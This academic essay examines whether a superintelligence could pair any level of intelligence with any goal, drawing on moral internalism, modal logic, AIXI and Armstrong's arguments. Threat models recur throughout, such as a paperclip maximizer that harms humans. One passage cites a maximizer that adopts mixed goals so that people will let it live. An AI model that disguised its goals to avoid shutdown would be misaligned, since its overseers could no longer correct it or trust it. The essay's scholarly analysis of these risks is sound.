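The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. This reply works against ordinary internalism, which leaves open how strong moral motivation is, but not against the Tall Order, on which moral knowledge always overrides other desires. The reply also slightly changes the example, since a machine that has to override moral motivation wants something besides paperclips.

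A more promising reply denies the knowledge premise by suggesting that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. Bostrom develops it later in the same paper. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might reason flawlessly about means but lack a faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully. Similarly, a colour-blind physicist can be the world's leading expert on the wavelengths of light without ever seeing red.

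Bostrom's remaining suggestion is an alien "optimization process" with nothing like human beliefs or desires. Internalism is a claim about agents who make moral judgements, so it wouldn't apply to a system that makes none.

Bostrom says that each of these would be enough to save the thesis, but he doesn't show that any of them holds. This hardly matters for the coherence reading, which only requires that we can describe a brilliant planner without a moral faculty and find no contradiction. The physical reading requires more, since planning ability and moral understanding might depend on the same machinery in any mind that physics allows.

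### Amoralists and weaker kinds of internalism

The standard argument against internalism appeals to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgements but doesn't care. As Bromwich (2013) explains, externalists use everyday examples of amoralism to show that the idea of such a person contains no contradiction.

Some cases are hard to deny. A woman with severe depression may still believe that she ought to visit her sick father, and feel no motivation to go. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, describe how cases like this have led many internalists to adopt conditional internalism:

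Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then she has some motivation to do it *if she meets condition C*.

The objection to orthogonality works only if every superintelligence has to meet condition C, and internalists disagree about what C is. Some say it is psychological normality, but an artificial mind needn't be normal by human standards. Others say it is a special sensitivity to the moral features of a situation, which is the kind of faculty Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could lack.

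The most threatening candidate for C is practical rationality, which a superintelligence might seem to have by definition. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that moral judgements are beliefs about what we have reason to do, so someone who isn't motivated by them is irrational by their own standards. One could add that a planner that doesn't act on its own conclusions is a bad planner, since a machine that concluded it should buy steel but didn't buy any wouldn't make many paperclips.

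But the conclusion about steel is about how to get more paperclips, and the machine is motivated to act on such conclusions. It could ignore its beliefs about moral reasons and still buy its steel on time. Smith might be right to call the machine irrational, and Parfit may be right to say the same of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, but this kind of irrationality doesn't stop the machine from planning well.

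Another weaker form, deferred internalism, comes close to supporting the orthogonality thesis. Deferred internalists say that an unmotivated moral judgement is genuine as long as it has the right connection to judgements that do motivate. For example, a woman who used to care about other people may still believe that a life of service is good after she has stopped caring. On some versions, a connection to the judgements of other people in the community is enough. If an AI that learned moral language from us counts as a member of our community, it could then make genuine moral judgements, and even know moral truths, without ever caring about them.

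### What internalism says about an unmoved machine

Dung thinks the objection fails even if strong internalism is true. Strong internalists allow that an ethics professor could write excellent papers on the duty to keep promises and then break all her promises without a qualm. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep them. Perhaps she says "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory, or perhaps she hasn't fully mastered the concept. Either way, she can still act like this, because internalism only limits what we may call a moral judgement.

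Similarly, it is necessary that no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can still marry. He then stops being a bachelor. Björklund and colleagues report the philosopher Jon Tresan's comparison with planets, which have to orbit a star. This is because our concept of a planet excludes any object that doesn't orbit a star, not because something in a planet's nature forces it to orbit one.

So a superintelligence could produce the best book on ethics ever written and then kill its readers to make paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that none of the book's sentences about right and wrong would express a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

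Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, draws a similar distinction. Lu proposes crediting an AI with ethics of its own only if it can reason about what is right, intends to do what is right, and can revise its principles on reflection. A system that could reason about morality but had no moral intentions would fail this test, though that wouldn't make it any worse at reasoning.

How fully Dung's reply answers the objection depends on why moral judgements motivate. If Tresan's comparison is right, a moral judgement can be an ordinary belief that we call "moral" only when motivation accompanies it. A paperclip maximizer could then have the same belief without the motivation. It would know everything we know, but we would not call its belief "moral".

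Other internalists, such as John McDowell, think that seeing what is right involves a state that motivates by its nature. On this view, a machine that isn't motivated to do what is right doesn't see what is right, and if moral realism is true, it is missing a fact. A critic can then ask how a superintelligence could miss facts that ordinary people know.

Dung answers that the machine fails to make moral judgements because it lacks a certain motivation, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. He thinks that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent can't have or learn some problem-solving ability unless it has particular final goals. For the objection to succeed, ignorance of moral facts would have to make the machine worse at something other than morality.

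### Does predicting people require moral knowledge?

A machine that didn't grasp moral truths might be worse at predicting human beings. People would try very hard to stop a paperclip maximizer on Earth, so it would have to anticipate what they would do. If people act partly on moral truths, the maximizer couldn't predict them well without grasping those truths, and if grasping a moral truth is motivating, learning to predict people would also give it some moral motivation.

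This is a better argument than the general claim that intelligent beings know more, because it involves a specific task at which the ignorant machine is supposed to fail. However, to predict what people will do, you need to know what they *believe* is right. An anthropologist can predict when the members of a religion will fast without believing that God wants them to. Moral truth can even be a poor guide to behaviour. Anyone who predicted an eighteenth-century slave trader's actions by working out what was right would have been badly wrong.

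The critic may reply that beliefs aren't enough in new situations, where people have to work out what their values imply. To follow their reasoning, the machine would need to see the point of those values, much as you need a sense of humour to guess which new joke will make an audience laugh. But a superintelligence could build a detailed model of a person and observe how the model responded. Just as a novelist can work out what a saint would do without being one, the superintelligence wouldn't have to share any moral judgements the model made.

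The argument also doesn't apply to a machine whose activities nobody notices, or to one so powerful that human resistance makes no difference. The orthogonality thesis requires only one possible world for each pairing of intelligence and goal, and a paperclip maximizer on a lifeless planet would have nobody to predict. So even if the argument were sound, it would be reassuring about the danger on Earth but wouldn't refute any of the three readings of the thesis.

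Someone who finds the objection's premises plausible but uncertain might reasonably have a credence of about 50% in the orthogonality thesis. Suppose they are 85% confident in moral realism, 80% confident that if realism is true, any superintelligence would know the moral truths, and 75% confident that if both hold, this knowledge would necessarily change its goals. Multiplying these gives a 51% probability that the objection succeeds, which leaves 49% for the thesis.

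The 49% measures our ignorance, not the share of superintelligences that would be dangerous. If the thesis is true, it isn't true by chance, so the figure is like being 49% confident in Goldbach's conjecture. The inputs also have to be our confidence that each claim holds necessarily. Being 80% confident that a superintelligence would *probably* learn moral truths isn't enough, because the thesis can be true even if the agents it describes are unlikely.

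### Two conceivability arguments in conflict

A critic can avoid the dispute about what counts as a judgement by making a claim directly about goals. Let *M* be the statement that every superintelligence has morality among its final goals. The critic thinks *M* is necessary because some moral truth irresistibly motivates any sufficiently intelligent mind.

The defender of orthogonality can conceive of a superintelligence that doesn't care about morality. By the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible, such an agent is possible:

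◇¬M

But the critic can apparently conceive of a moral truth that necessarily motivates every superintelligence. By the same principle, that is possible too:

◇□M

The box (□) means "necessarily", so the formula means that *M* is possibly necessary. In S5, the system of modal logic that most philosophers accept for metaphysical possibility, the two claims contradict each other, even though the critic's claim that there *might* be such a truth sounds modest.

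The characteristic axiom of S5 says that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. In terms of possible worlds, what is possible doesn't vary from one world to another. The derivation takes three steps:

1. ◇¬M → □◇¬M. This is the axiom, applied to "not *M*".
2. ¬□◇¬M → ¬◇¬M. This is the same statement in its contrapositive form: if *A* implies *B*, then not-*B* implies not-*A*.
3. ◇□M → □M. This rewrites the second step, since "not necessarily possible that not *M*" means "possibly necessary that *M*", and "not possible that not *M*" means "necessarily *M*".

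So if *M* is possibly necessary, it is necessary, and an amoral superintelligence is impossible. If an amoral superintelligence is possible, *M* isn't possibly necessary. Both starting premises seem hard to reject, but accepting either one means rejecting the other.

The same thing happens with Alvin Plantinga's modal ontological argument for the existence of God (1974). Plantinga defines a maximally great being as one that is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good in every possible world. If such a being is possible, it exists in some world, so by definition it exists in every world, including ours. An atheist can reply that it is also possible that there is no maximally great being. If even one world lacks such a being, then no world contains one, because it would have to exist in all of them. Both arguments are valid, so their validity doesn't settle which possibility to accept.

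Häggström's reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors has a version of this problem. Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't use its intelligence to recognize that protecting ecosystems is a better goal, and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which the Tall Order denies.

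### What could break the tie

The defender has to conceive of only a single agent in a single situation, while the critic has to conceive of something that holds in *every* possible world, which is much harder. We can easily imagine a world in which something like Plato's Form of the Good turns every mind that perceives it into a saint. But that world is compatible with other worlds that have no such Form and contain paperclip maximizers. The conflict arises only if we add that the Form exists and has the same effect in every world, and what we imagined doesn't include that. Similarly, someone who imagines a thousand even numbers that are each the sum of two primes hasn't imagined that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

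This favours the defender but isn't decisive. The critic can answer that the defender hasn't pictured the whole agent either, and has only described its behaviour and declared that it understands morality.

A rule about the burden of proof might help. Björklund and colleagues report an argument by Sigrún Svavarsdóttir that the burden falls on whoever wants to rule out possible explanations of someone's behaviour. When a person seems to make moral judgements without being motivated, the simplest explanation is that they are doing just that. The internalist rules this explanation out, and so must give a reason. But the rule needs careful wording, because if we presume that anything is possible until someone proves otherwise, we must also presume that *M* is possibly necessary, which brings back the contradiction.

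Surveys bear mainly on the version of the objection that relies on the meaning of "moral judgement". When Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, most said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without any motivation to follow them. This suggests that internalism isn't part of the ordinary concept of moral judgement, but it leaves open whether intelligence and morality have a deeper connection that the concept doesn't include.

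An actual amoralist would be better evidence, because whatever is actual is possible. Adina Roskies argued that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are amoralists. They pass tests of moral reasoning but don't seem to be motivated by moral considerations. Her critics have questioned whether these patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation. If Roskies is right, every version of strong internalism is false. *M* could still be true, because it concerns superintelligences and her patients have ordinary human intelligence.

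*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* sets the dispute over moral realism aside because observation can't currently settle it, while the question of which motivations could exist is mainly empirical. This is reasonable if we want to know what people are likely to build. But if the Tall Order is true, the answer to the supposedly empirical question follows from philosophy, so anyone who sets the dispute aside is assuming that the objection fails.

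It would help most if the critic explained how a moral truth could influence a planner's choices. Mackie argued that objective values would need a kind of "to-be-pursuedness" built into them, unlike anything else we know of, and he concluded that there aren't any. Such values could be strange without being contradictory, so his argument doesn't show that they are inconceivable. But the critic still has to explain how they would work, while the defender can already explain how an amoral planner would work. It predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones that lead to the most paperclips.

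The missing explanation matters most for physical possibility. Häggström remarks that if the Tall Order holds, the laws of nature both allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of it will strive for what is objectively good. Suppose engineers built a moral superintelligence and then made a copy that ranked outcomes by the number of paperclips instead. If the guarantee held, the copy would have to lose its ability to plan or start caring about morality again, and nobody has proposed a physical process that would cause either change.

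## What idealized agents show about physical possibility

One way to explain how an amoral planner could work is to write a formula for it. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an agent that can learn to collect reward in any environment a computer program could generate. AIXI is an idealized agent, meaning it is specified mathematically and has resources that no real system has. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis cite it as evidence that high intelligence can serve any goal, and some argue from it that our physical laws also allow highly intelligent agents with any goal.

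### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models an agent and its environment as taking turns. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. The interaction lasts *m* cycles, and the agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible.

AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. To choose an action, it follows these steps:

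1. It keeps every program that would have produced exactly the percepts it has received so far, given the actions it has taken.
2. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict how much reward each action would lead to, assuming that it will also choose the best action in every later cycle.
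4. It takes the action with the highest expected total, receives a new percept and starts again.

The formula is:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

W is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program *q* that turns the actions a₁…aₘ into the percepts e₁…eₘ. Σ(e) adds up the results for every possible percept, max(a) takes the highest value that any action gives, and arg max picks the action that gives that value. The formula alternates between max and Σ because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts.

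Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one 100 bits long and the other 103. The shorter one counts eight times as much. It predicts 10 points of reward for pressing a green button and 0 for a red one, while the longer one predicts 0 for green and 40 for red. Green scores 8 × 10 = 80 and red scores 1 × 40 = 40, so AIXI presses green.

AIXI needs no added curiosity. An action that would show which program is right helps it collect more reward later, so exploring already gets a high score, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. According to the same paper, no agent collects more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, if the average uses AIXI's own weights, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first move decides everything. In one, pressing 0 leads to heaven and pressing 1 leads to hell,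 and in the other it's the reverse. No agent that doesn't know at the start which world it is in can do well in both. Armstrong's claim that AIXI is more successful at reaching its goals than any other agent, "up to a finite constant", is too strong, since that constant could be a whole lifetime's reward.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave terribly. For example, AIXI might give so much weight to the idea that breaking a certain habit leads to hell that it never tests this.

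### Where the goal enters

Armstrong argues that AIXI can have any measurable goal, because we can pair the goal with a reward signal, for example by rewarding AIXI for making paperclips.

This doesn't quite give us agents with different final goals. Someone who works only for money doesn't change his final goal when he leaves a paperclip factory for a hospital. Similarly, the original AIXI's final goal is reward in every environment, whatever people reward it for. Hutter's description of the model as "parameter-free" is accurate, because the reward comes from the environment and the agent has no setting for its goal.

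In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the total reward, [rₖ + … + rₘ], with a utility function *u*, which can give any score to a whole history of actions and percepts. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous *u*. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the score. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprise, are a special case.

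With this change the goal is a free parameter. Suppose the points in the button example are paperclips, and the shorter program also predicts five thumbtacks from the red button, while the longer program predicts none from either button. An agent that values thumbtacks would score green at 0 and red at 8 × 5 = 40, and press red. It would have the same beliefs as the paperclip agent and give them the same weights.

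### What a formula proves

A formula is better evidence of coherence than a mental picture because it leaves less out. The generalized formula specifies what the agent does after every possible history. It uses only programs, sums and maxima, so if it contained a contradiction, ordinary mathematics would contain one too.

Writing a formula can also expose problems that imagination misses. Hutter describes a worker who is rewarded only for holidays and earns *l* days of holiday by working √*l* days in a row, so 10 days of work earn 100 days off. A worker with a fixed lifetime should work for a while and then take one long holiday. An immortal worker can always do better by working one more day, so there is no best day to stop, and if he keeps reasoning this way he never takes a holiday. An immortal paperclip maximizer that can always build another factory before making any paperclips has the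 same problem. Sometimes, then, no policy fits the description "an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible, forever", even though it sounds coherent. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring *u* to be continuous.

The AIXI formula supports the orthogonality thesis only if it describes an intelligent agent with a final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. They think a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and perhaps change them, as people do. If they are right, AIXI is evidence only about intelligence in Bostrom's thin sense.

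Mathematical existence is different from physical existence. The number written as 10^200 sevens in a row exists, but the observable universe is too small to write it out in. AIXI exists in the same way, as a rule that pairs every history with an action, and the rule would be just as well defined if nothing physical could follow it.

A big enough universe would have room to write out a number of any finite length, but no computer of any size could run AIXI, for reasons related to Turing's proof that no program can tell which programs eventually stop. A computer that runs AIXI is therefore a contradiction, although the definition of AIXI is consistent. AIXI is metaphysically possible as a working agent only if some possible world contains something more powerful than a computer. One example would be a machine that took 30 seconds over its first step and half as long over each step as over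 the one before, since it would finish infinitely many steps in a minute. People who think that our laws of nature hold in every possible world will presumably say that such a machine is metaphysically impossible.

### What separates AIXI from a physical agent

AIXI is defined with no limit on computation, so it can do things that no physical agent could. Hutter considers giving it an encrypted message and the public key. A short program can decrypt the message by trying every possible factor of the key, so AIXI needs to learn very little to read it. On a real computer, that program might take longer than the age of the universe.

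AIXI also stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Nothing in the game can overwrite the player. A physical agent has a body and a power supply that obey the same laws as everything else. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out. It would stop for good before it could learn from experience that batteries matter, so it needs some built-in knowledge of how to survive.

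AIXI also cannot model itself. It considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below with increasing accuracy, and no program can approximate AIXI in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider environments that contain another AIXI. If two paperclip maximizers of this kind met, neither would have a correct model of the other.

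The most important limit for the claim about "any goal" is that AIXI can value only what appears in its history. Even after Wyeth and Hutter's change, *u* gives the same score to any two worlds that produce the same actions and percepts. One could be full of paperclips and the other could contain only a convincing film of them. If the film were easier to produce, the agent would choose it. AIXI also couldn't value paperclips that outlast it, whereas Bostrom's maximizer would melt itself down to make the last batch.

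We could let *u* also depend on the program *q*, since *q* is a complete model of a world. But we would then have to specify which of the program's internal states are paperclips, and a program can predict every percept without having any part that corresponds to a paperclip. Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital that it wouldn't be easy to adapt AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, to care about creating massive diamonds in its environment. The thesis could still be true, because it requires only that some design exist for each goal, but the AIXI family doesn't prove it for goals about the world.

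Armstrong describes another idealized agent, which is less exact than AIXI but a better example of a paperclip maximizer. It draws on Laplace's demon, a being Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814 that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. Armstrong puts a supercomputer with this sort of ability outside the universe and has it advise an obedient agent inside. The supercomputer calculates how many paperclips would result from each piece of advice it could give, then gives the advice with the highest count. Because it calculates the world itself, and not just what a camera would show, its goal can concern real paperclips. Someone still has to define a paperclip in terms of particles, but that seems possible in principle.

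### AIXItl and the size of the universe

Hutter designed AIXItl so that a computer could run it. It competes with every program that is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps to choose an action. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs that it can prove never overstate the reward they expect.
2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits, and cuts off any program that takes more than *t* steps.
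3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs, each of which suggests an action and predicts a reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

AIXItl has roughly 2^*l* programs to run, so each cycle takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-character text message, there are about 10^301 programs, and AIXItl would need about that many steps to choose one action even if each program took only a single step.

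Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, estimated how many elementary operations the universe can have performed so far. Quantum mechanics sets a limit, proportional to a system's energy, on how fast the system can move from one distinguishable state to another. Lloyd took the energy of all the matter within the horizon, the part of the universe we could have received information from, and multiplied the corresponding rate by the universe's age:

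number of operations ≈ ρc⁵T⁴/ħ

Here ρ is the density of matter, c the speed of light, T the age of the universe and ħ the reduced Planck constant. A density of about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years give a result of about 10^120.

A single action by AIXItl would take about 10^181 times as many operations as the universe has performed. The gap is so big that errors in these rough estimates matter little. A quantum search, which needs only about the square root of the number of tries, would still take about 10^150 operations. In Lloyd's model, the total grows with the square of the universe's age, so reaching the required 10^301 operations would take a universe about 10^90 times as old as ours. The operations performed so far would be enough only for programs up to about 398 bits, or 50 characters, long. The search for proofs would take even more steps, about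 10^3,018 by Hutter's formula for the set-up time if the proofs were up to 10,000 bits long.

Lloyd's estimates also imply that Laplace's demon has to be outside the universe. He argues that simulating the whole universe would take at least about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, so a demon inside it would need all of the universe's matter for its computer.

These numbers rule out AIXItl as a physical agent, but they don't rule out every agent with the same goal, because showing that one method is infeasible tells us little about the others. For example, alphabetizing 100 names by trying every possible order might take about 10^158 tries, which is also far more than the universe could have done. But anyone with the names on cards can sort them in a few minutes.

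The factor 2^*l* is also the same for every goal, so it gives no more reason to doubt that a superintelligence could want paperclips than to doubt that one could want to cure cancer.

However, Hutter proved only that AIXItl does at least as well as any program it chooses from, judged by the rewards the programs can justify expecting. If no short program is good at pursuing some goal, AIXItl won't be either, so the theorem can't show that capable agents exist for every goal. Hutter adds that AIXItl could overlook programs that act well but take unreasonably long to justify what they do.

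### Embedded versions since 2025

Researchers have recently tried to make AIXI more like an agent that is part of its environment. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its percepts with the same universal theory, as if the same laws produced both. They prove that its predictions can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the agent's last action. If an adversary picks the actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero. Rescaling its predictions so that they add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would choose the troublesome actions itself.

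Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device. This lets the agent consider environments that contain agents like itself. A computer can approximate reflective AIXI with an algorithm that gives better answers the longer it runs. But reflective AIXI is still a model of intelligence with unlimited computation, so Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

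Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment, and it plans only one step ahead. Its theory has to assume that the best way of behaving is among those the agent considers. Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards realism by treating an agent as just some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

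*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) are also about agents that are part of the world they act in. The second paper notes that AIXI and its way of weighting programs are both incomputable, so practical approximations are an important research topic. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man.

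The problems in this work concern learning and self-prediction, and they seem to arise whatever the agent values. Nobody has found that making an agent part of its world restricts the final goals it can have. But none of these models yet describes a superintelligence that could run on a physical computer, so they provide little evidence about whether the orthogonality thesis holds as a claim about physical possibility.

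### Armstrong's unlimited designer

Armstrong knows that AIXI can't exist in our world, and he tries to get around this with a thought experiment. An agent with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal *G* designs the AI that would accomplish *G* most effectively, out of all those that could exist in our world. Armstrong says this AI is the intelligent real-world agent we were looking for, and that it doesn't matter that its designer is impossible.

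Armstrong is right that it doesn't matter that his designer is impossible. If only finitely many designs would fit in our universe, one of them must be the best at accomplishing *G*, or tied for best, whether or not anyone is there to find it. But the best design may still be bad at accomplishing *G*. An unlimited engineer who wanted a faster-than-light spaceship would design the fastest ship that physics allows, and it would still be slower than light. Similarly, Armstrong's designer gives us the best physically possible pursuer of *G*. People who deny the orthogonality thesis think that for many goals even the best pursuer would be mediocre, and the thought experiment doesn't show that they're wrong.

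Accomplishing *G* is also different from wanting it. The most effective paperclip producer might not be an agent whose only final goal is paperclips. Miller and colleagues' maximizer makes more paperclips by giving itself mixed goals, so that people will let it live. A designer who foresaw this might build an agent with mixed goals from the start. Such an agent might still pass Armstrong's informal test for having *G*, but its final goal would be something else, so it could be good at accomplishing *G* without being an example of the thesis.

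### Seven consequences of denial

Armstrong supports the thought experiment by listing seven claims that someone would have to accept if no efficient real-world agent could have goal *G*. He considers them extraordinarily strong, although he admits that the other six follow from the first and only illustrate it. An implausible consequence is still evidence against the claim that implies it, so each is worth checking.

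| What the denier would have to accept | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal *G* | Nothing, because this is the denial itself |
| 2. A being with unlimited resources and goal *G* would fail to design one | Nothing, because nobody can design what can't exist |
| 3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one in a million years | Little, unless we already think the task is possible |
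| 4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve *G* couldn't do so | The most, because we know what societies can do |
| 5. Neither could any alien society | Little, because we know nothing about aliens |
| 6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue *G* | As much as the evidence from trained systems allows |
| 7. No evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent | Something for goals like ours, but little for paperclips |

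The third consequence sounds impressive because a million years is a long time, but failing for that long would seem strange only to someone who thought the task could be done. Mathematicians could spend a million years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, and they would fail because it's impossible.

Unlike the others, the fourth claim treats the society itself as the algorithm that pursues *G*. Armstrong says this claim seems to go against everything we know about human nature, and he has a point. The United States landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy asked for it. If a powerful alien threatened to destroy us unless we made paperclips, we would make an enormous number of them.

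However, such a society would make paperclips in order to survive, so paperclips would be an instrumental goal. Someone who denies the thesis can accept that clever people would make paperclips under threat, and still say that nothing very clever could want paperclips for their own sake. The fourth consequence follows from the first only if "having goal *G*" covers a society acting under threat, and the denier never claimed that having a goal in that sense was impossible.

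The example still narrows the dispute, because it shows that our world allows very effective planning for paperclips. Anyone who thinks an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake couldn't plan this well has to explain why changing the motive would make the planning worse. Armstrong's example of an unlimited designer doesn't require this explanation, because it leaves open how good the best pursuer of *G* would be.

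### From unlimited to limited agents

Yudkowsky's Arbital page argues more directly from idealized agents to real ones. We can write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimize any goal, and there is "no known reason" to expect that maximizers of worthwhile happiness have versions with limited computing power while paperclip maximizers don't. Someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing all sapient life would have to believe that researchers can turn the formula into an efficient program for that goal but not for making paperclips.

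Part of this argument is strong, because anyone who thinks that efficiency favours kindness has to say which step in making the program faster depends on the goal being kind. But we can't safely assume in general that what holds for unlimited agents also holds for limited ones. An agent that can try every possibility can find the shortest route through 100 cities in much the same way as it puts 100 names in order, by checking every arrangement. With limited time the two tasks are very different, because there are quick ways to sort names but no known method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly on every map. So two goals that an unlimited agent could pursue equally well may differ a lot in difficulty for a limited one.

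Some goals are certainly worse in this respect. Yudkowsky's example is wanting a cryptographic hash of the state of the whole universe to equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do this even for a huge reward, so he restricts the thesis to tractable goals. Making paperclips is tractable because we know how to do it, and paperclips are much easier to count than happiness.

He also reports a possible reason for an asymmetry between goals, which he attributes to Christiano. Perhaps a powerful agent with limited resources could only have stable goals that are direct functions of its sense data, because it couldn't adequately supervise any others as it retrained parts of itself. AIXI's goals are of this kind. Christiano doesn't think this is the most likely possibility, but he gives it significant probability. If he is right, an agent that wanted to *see* paperclips might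 be possible, while one that wanted there to *be* paperclips, or wanted people to flourish, might not last. This possibility is a reason to doubt that a powerful agent could keep every kind of goal, though not a reason to expect it to be kind.

"No known reason" is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for one, but the models they could study were still far from practical. According to the Arbital page, the most advanced agents that could reason about themselves in early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. Taken literally as 2^(2^*n*), that time exceeds Lloyd's 10^120 at *n* = 9. Most of the work of making such agents efficient remains to be done, and a difference between goals could appear at any stage of it.

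### Who has to prove what

Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis both make claims about physical possibility, and both should support them. The defender claims that the laws of physics allow an intelligent agent for almost every goal. A critic who says that every physically possible superintelligence must be kind makes a claim at least as strong. Presuming that whatever nobody has refuted is possible would unfairly favour the defender, while Norton's view that the possible is what our evidence positively supports would favour the critic just as unfairly.

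The generalized AIXI formula and Laplace's demon strongly support the coherence of the orthogonality thesis because they show how a paperclip maximizer would choose its actions. For physical possibility, the formula mainly helps by showing that planning and valuing can be separate parts of one design. A critic who says they can't be separate in any physical machine must now explain what joins them. But a critic who says only that we don't yet know whether physics allows a superintelligent paperclip maximizer doesn't have to explain this, and the thesis's defenders need evidence about agents with limited time and memory to answer that critic.

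## Arguments for physical possibility from bounded agents

Anything that exists obeys the laws of nature, so it is nomologically possible. Real agents are therefore better evidence of physical possibility than AIXI, which no computer could run. We know from the human brain that about 20 watts is enough for human-level intelligence, even without a theory of intelligence.

But the rule covers only what exists, and nobody has built a superintelligence. Any argument from real agents to superintelligent ones therefore needs a further premise, which is easy to overlook when the real cases are vivid.

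### Human goals and copied brains

Armstrong starts from the variety of human motives. People have devoted themselves to God, murder and accountancy, and crowds used to enjoy watching executions. He argues that if even one person has had a certain goal, and we can program an AI at all, then we could probably build a human-level AI with the same goal. The most direct way would be whole brain emulation, which means running a digital copy of that person's brain on a computer, because a faithful copy would have the same goals.

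This argument is strong at the human level. Physics allows every combination of intelligence and goals that a person has had, and anyone who thinks a copied brain would have the original's desires has to accept that the same combinations are possible in machines. Some of these combinations are ugly. Armstrong mentions the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme and experimented on prisoners.

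But humans cover only a small part of Bostrom's graph. They share their ancestors and most of their needs, and each of them wants many things at once. Even an obsessive collector gets hungry and cares what other people think, so probably nobody has ever had only one final goal. The human examples are therefore consistent with the view that evolved intelligence always comes with an organism's needs.

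Armstrong suggests several ways to reach stranger goals. Engineers could reward an emulated saint for ever more saintly behaviour, or run societies of AIs under unusual social pressures. They could also edit goals directly. Armstrong imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in poor countries but has no wish to meet the people he saves. The engineers replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips", and the worker pursues the new goal as he did the old one.

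Armstrong admits that this is more speculative. The charity worker presumably wants to save lives because he thinks death is terrible. If the engineers changed only his goal, nothing else in his mind would support the new one, and he might soon wonder why he was pursuing it. A deeper operation might work, since physics allows his synapses to be arranged in many ways. But a critic doubts that any of these arrangements would produce a competent man who cares only about paperclips.

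Extending the argument to superintelligence requires the premise that a mind like this could become much more capable without losing its goal. Speeding the mind up seems the least disruptive way to make it more capable. A computer that ran an emulated engineer 1,000 times faster than normal would give her a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. But people's aims often shift within a decade, and nobody knows what would remain of hers after a thousand years. We could restart her from the same saved state every morning, but then she would forget what she had learned. Armstrong uses the argument only for human-level AIs, and he says that the thesis seems "most vulnerable" for superhuman ones.

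### The gunman and the aliens

People pursue many more things as means than for their own sake. They fill in forms, walk other people's dogs and design weapons, usually because someone pays them. Armstrong asks whether an AI could have any of these instrumental goals as a final goal, which would greatly widen the range of possible final goals.

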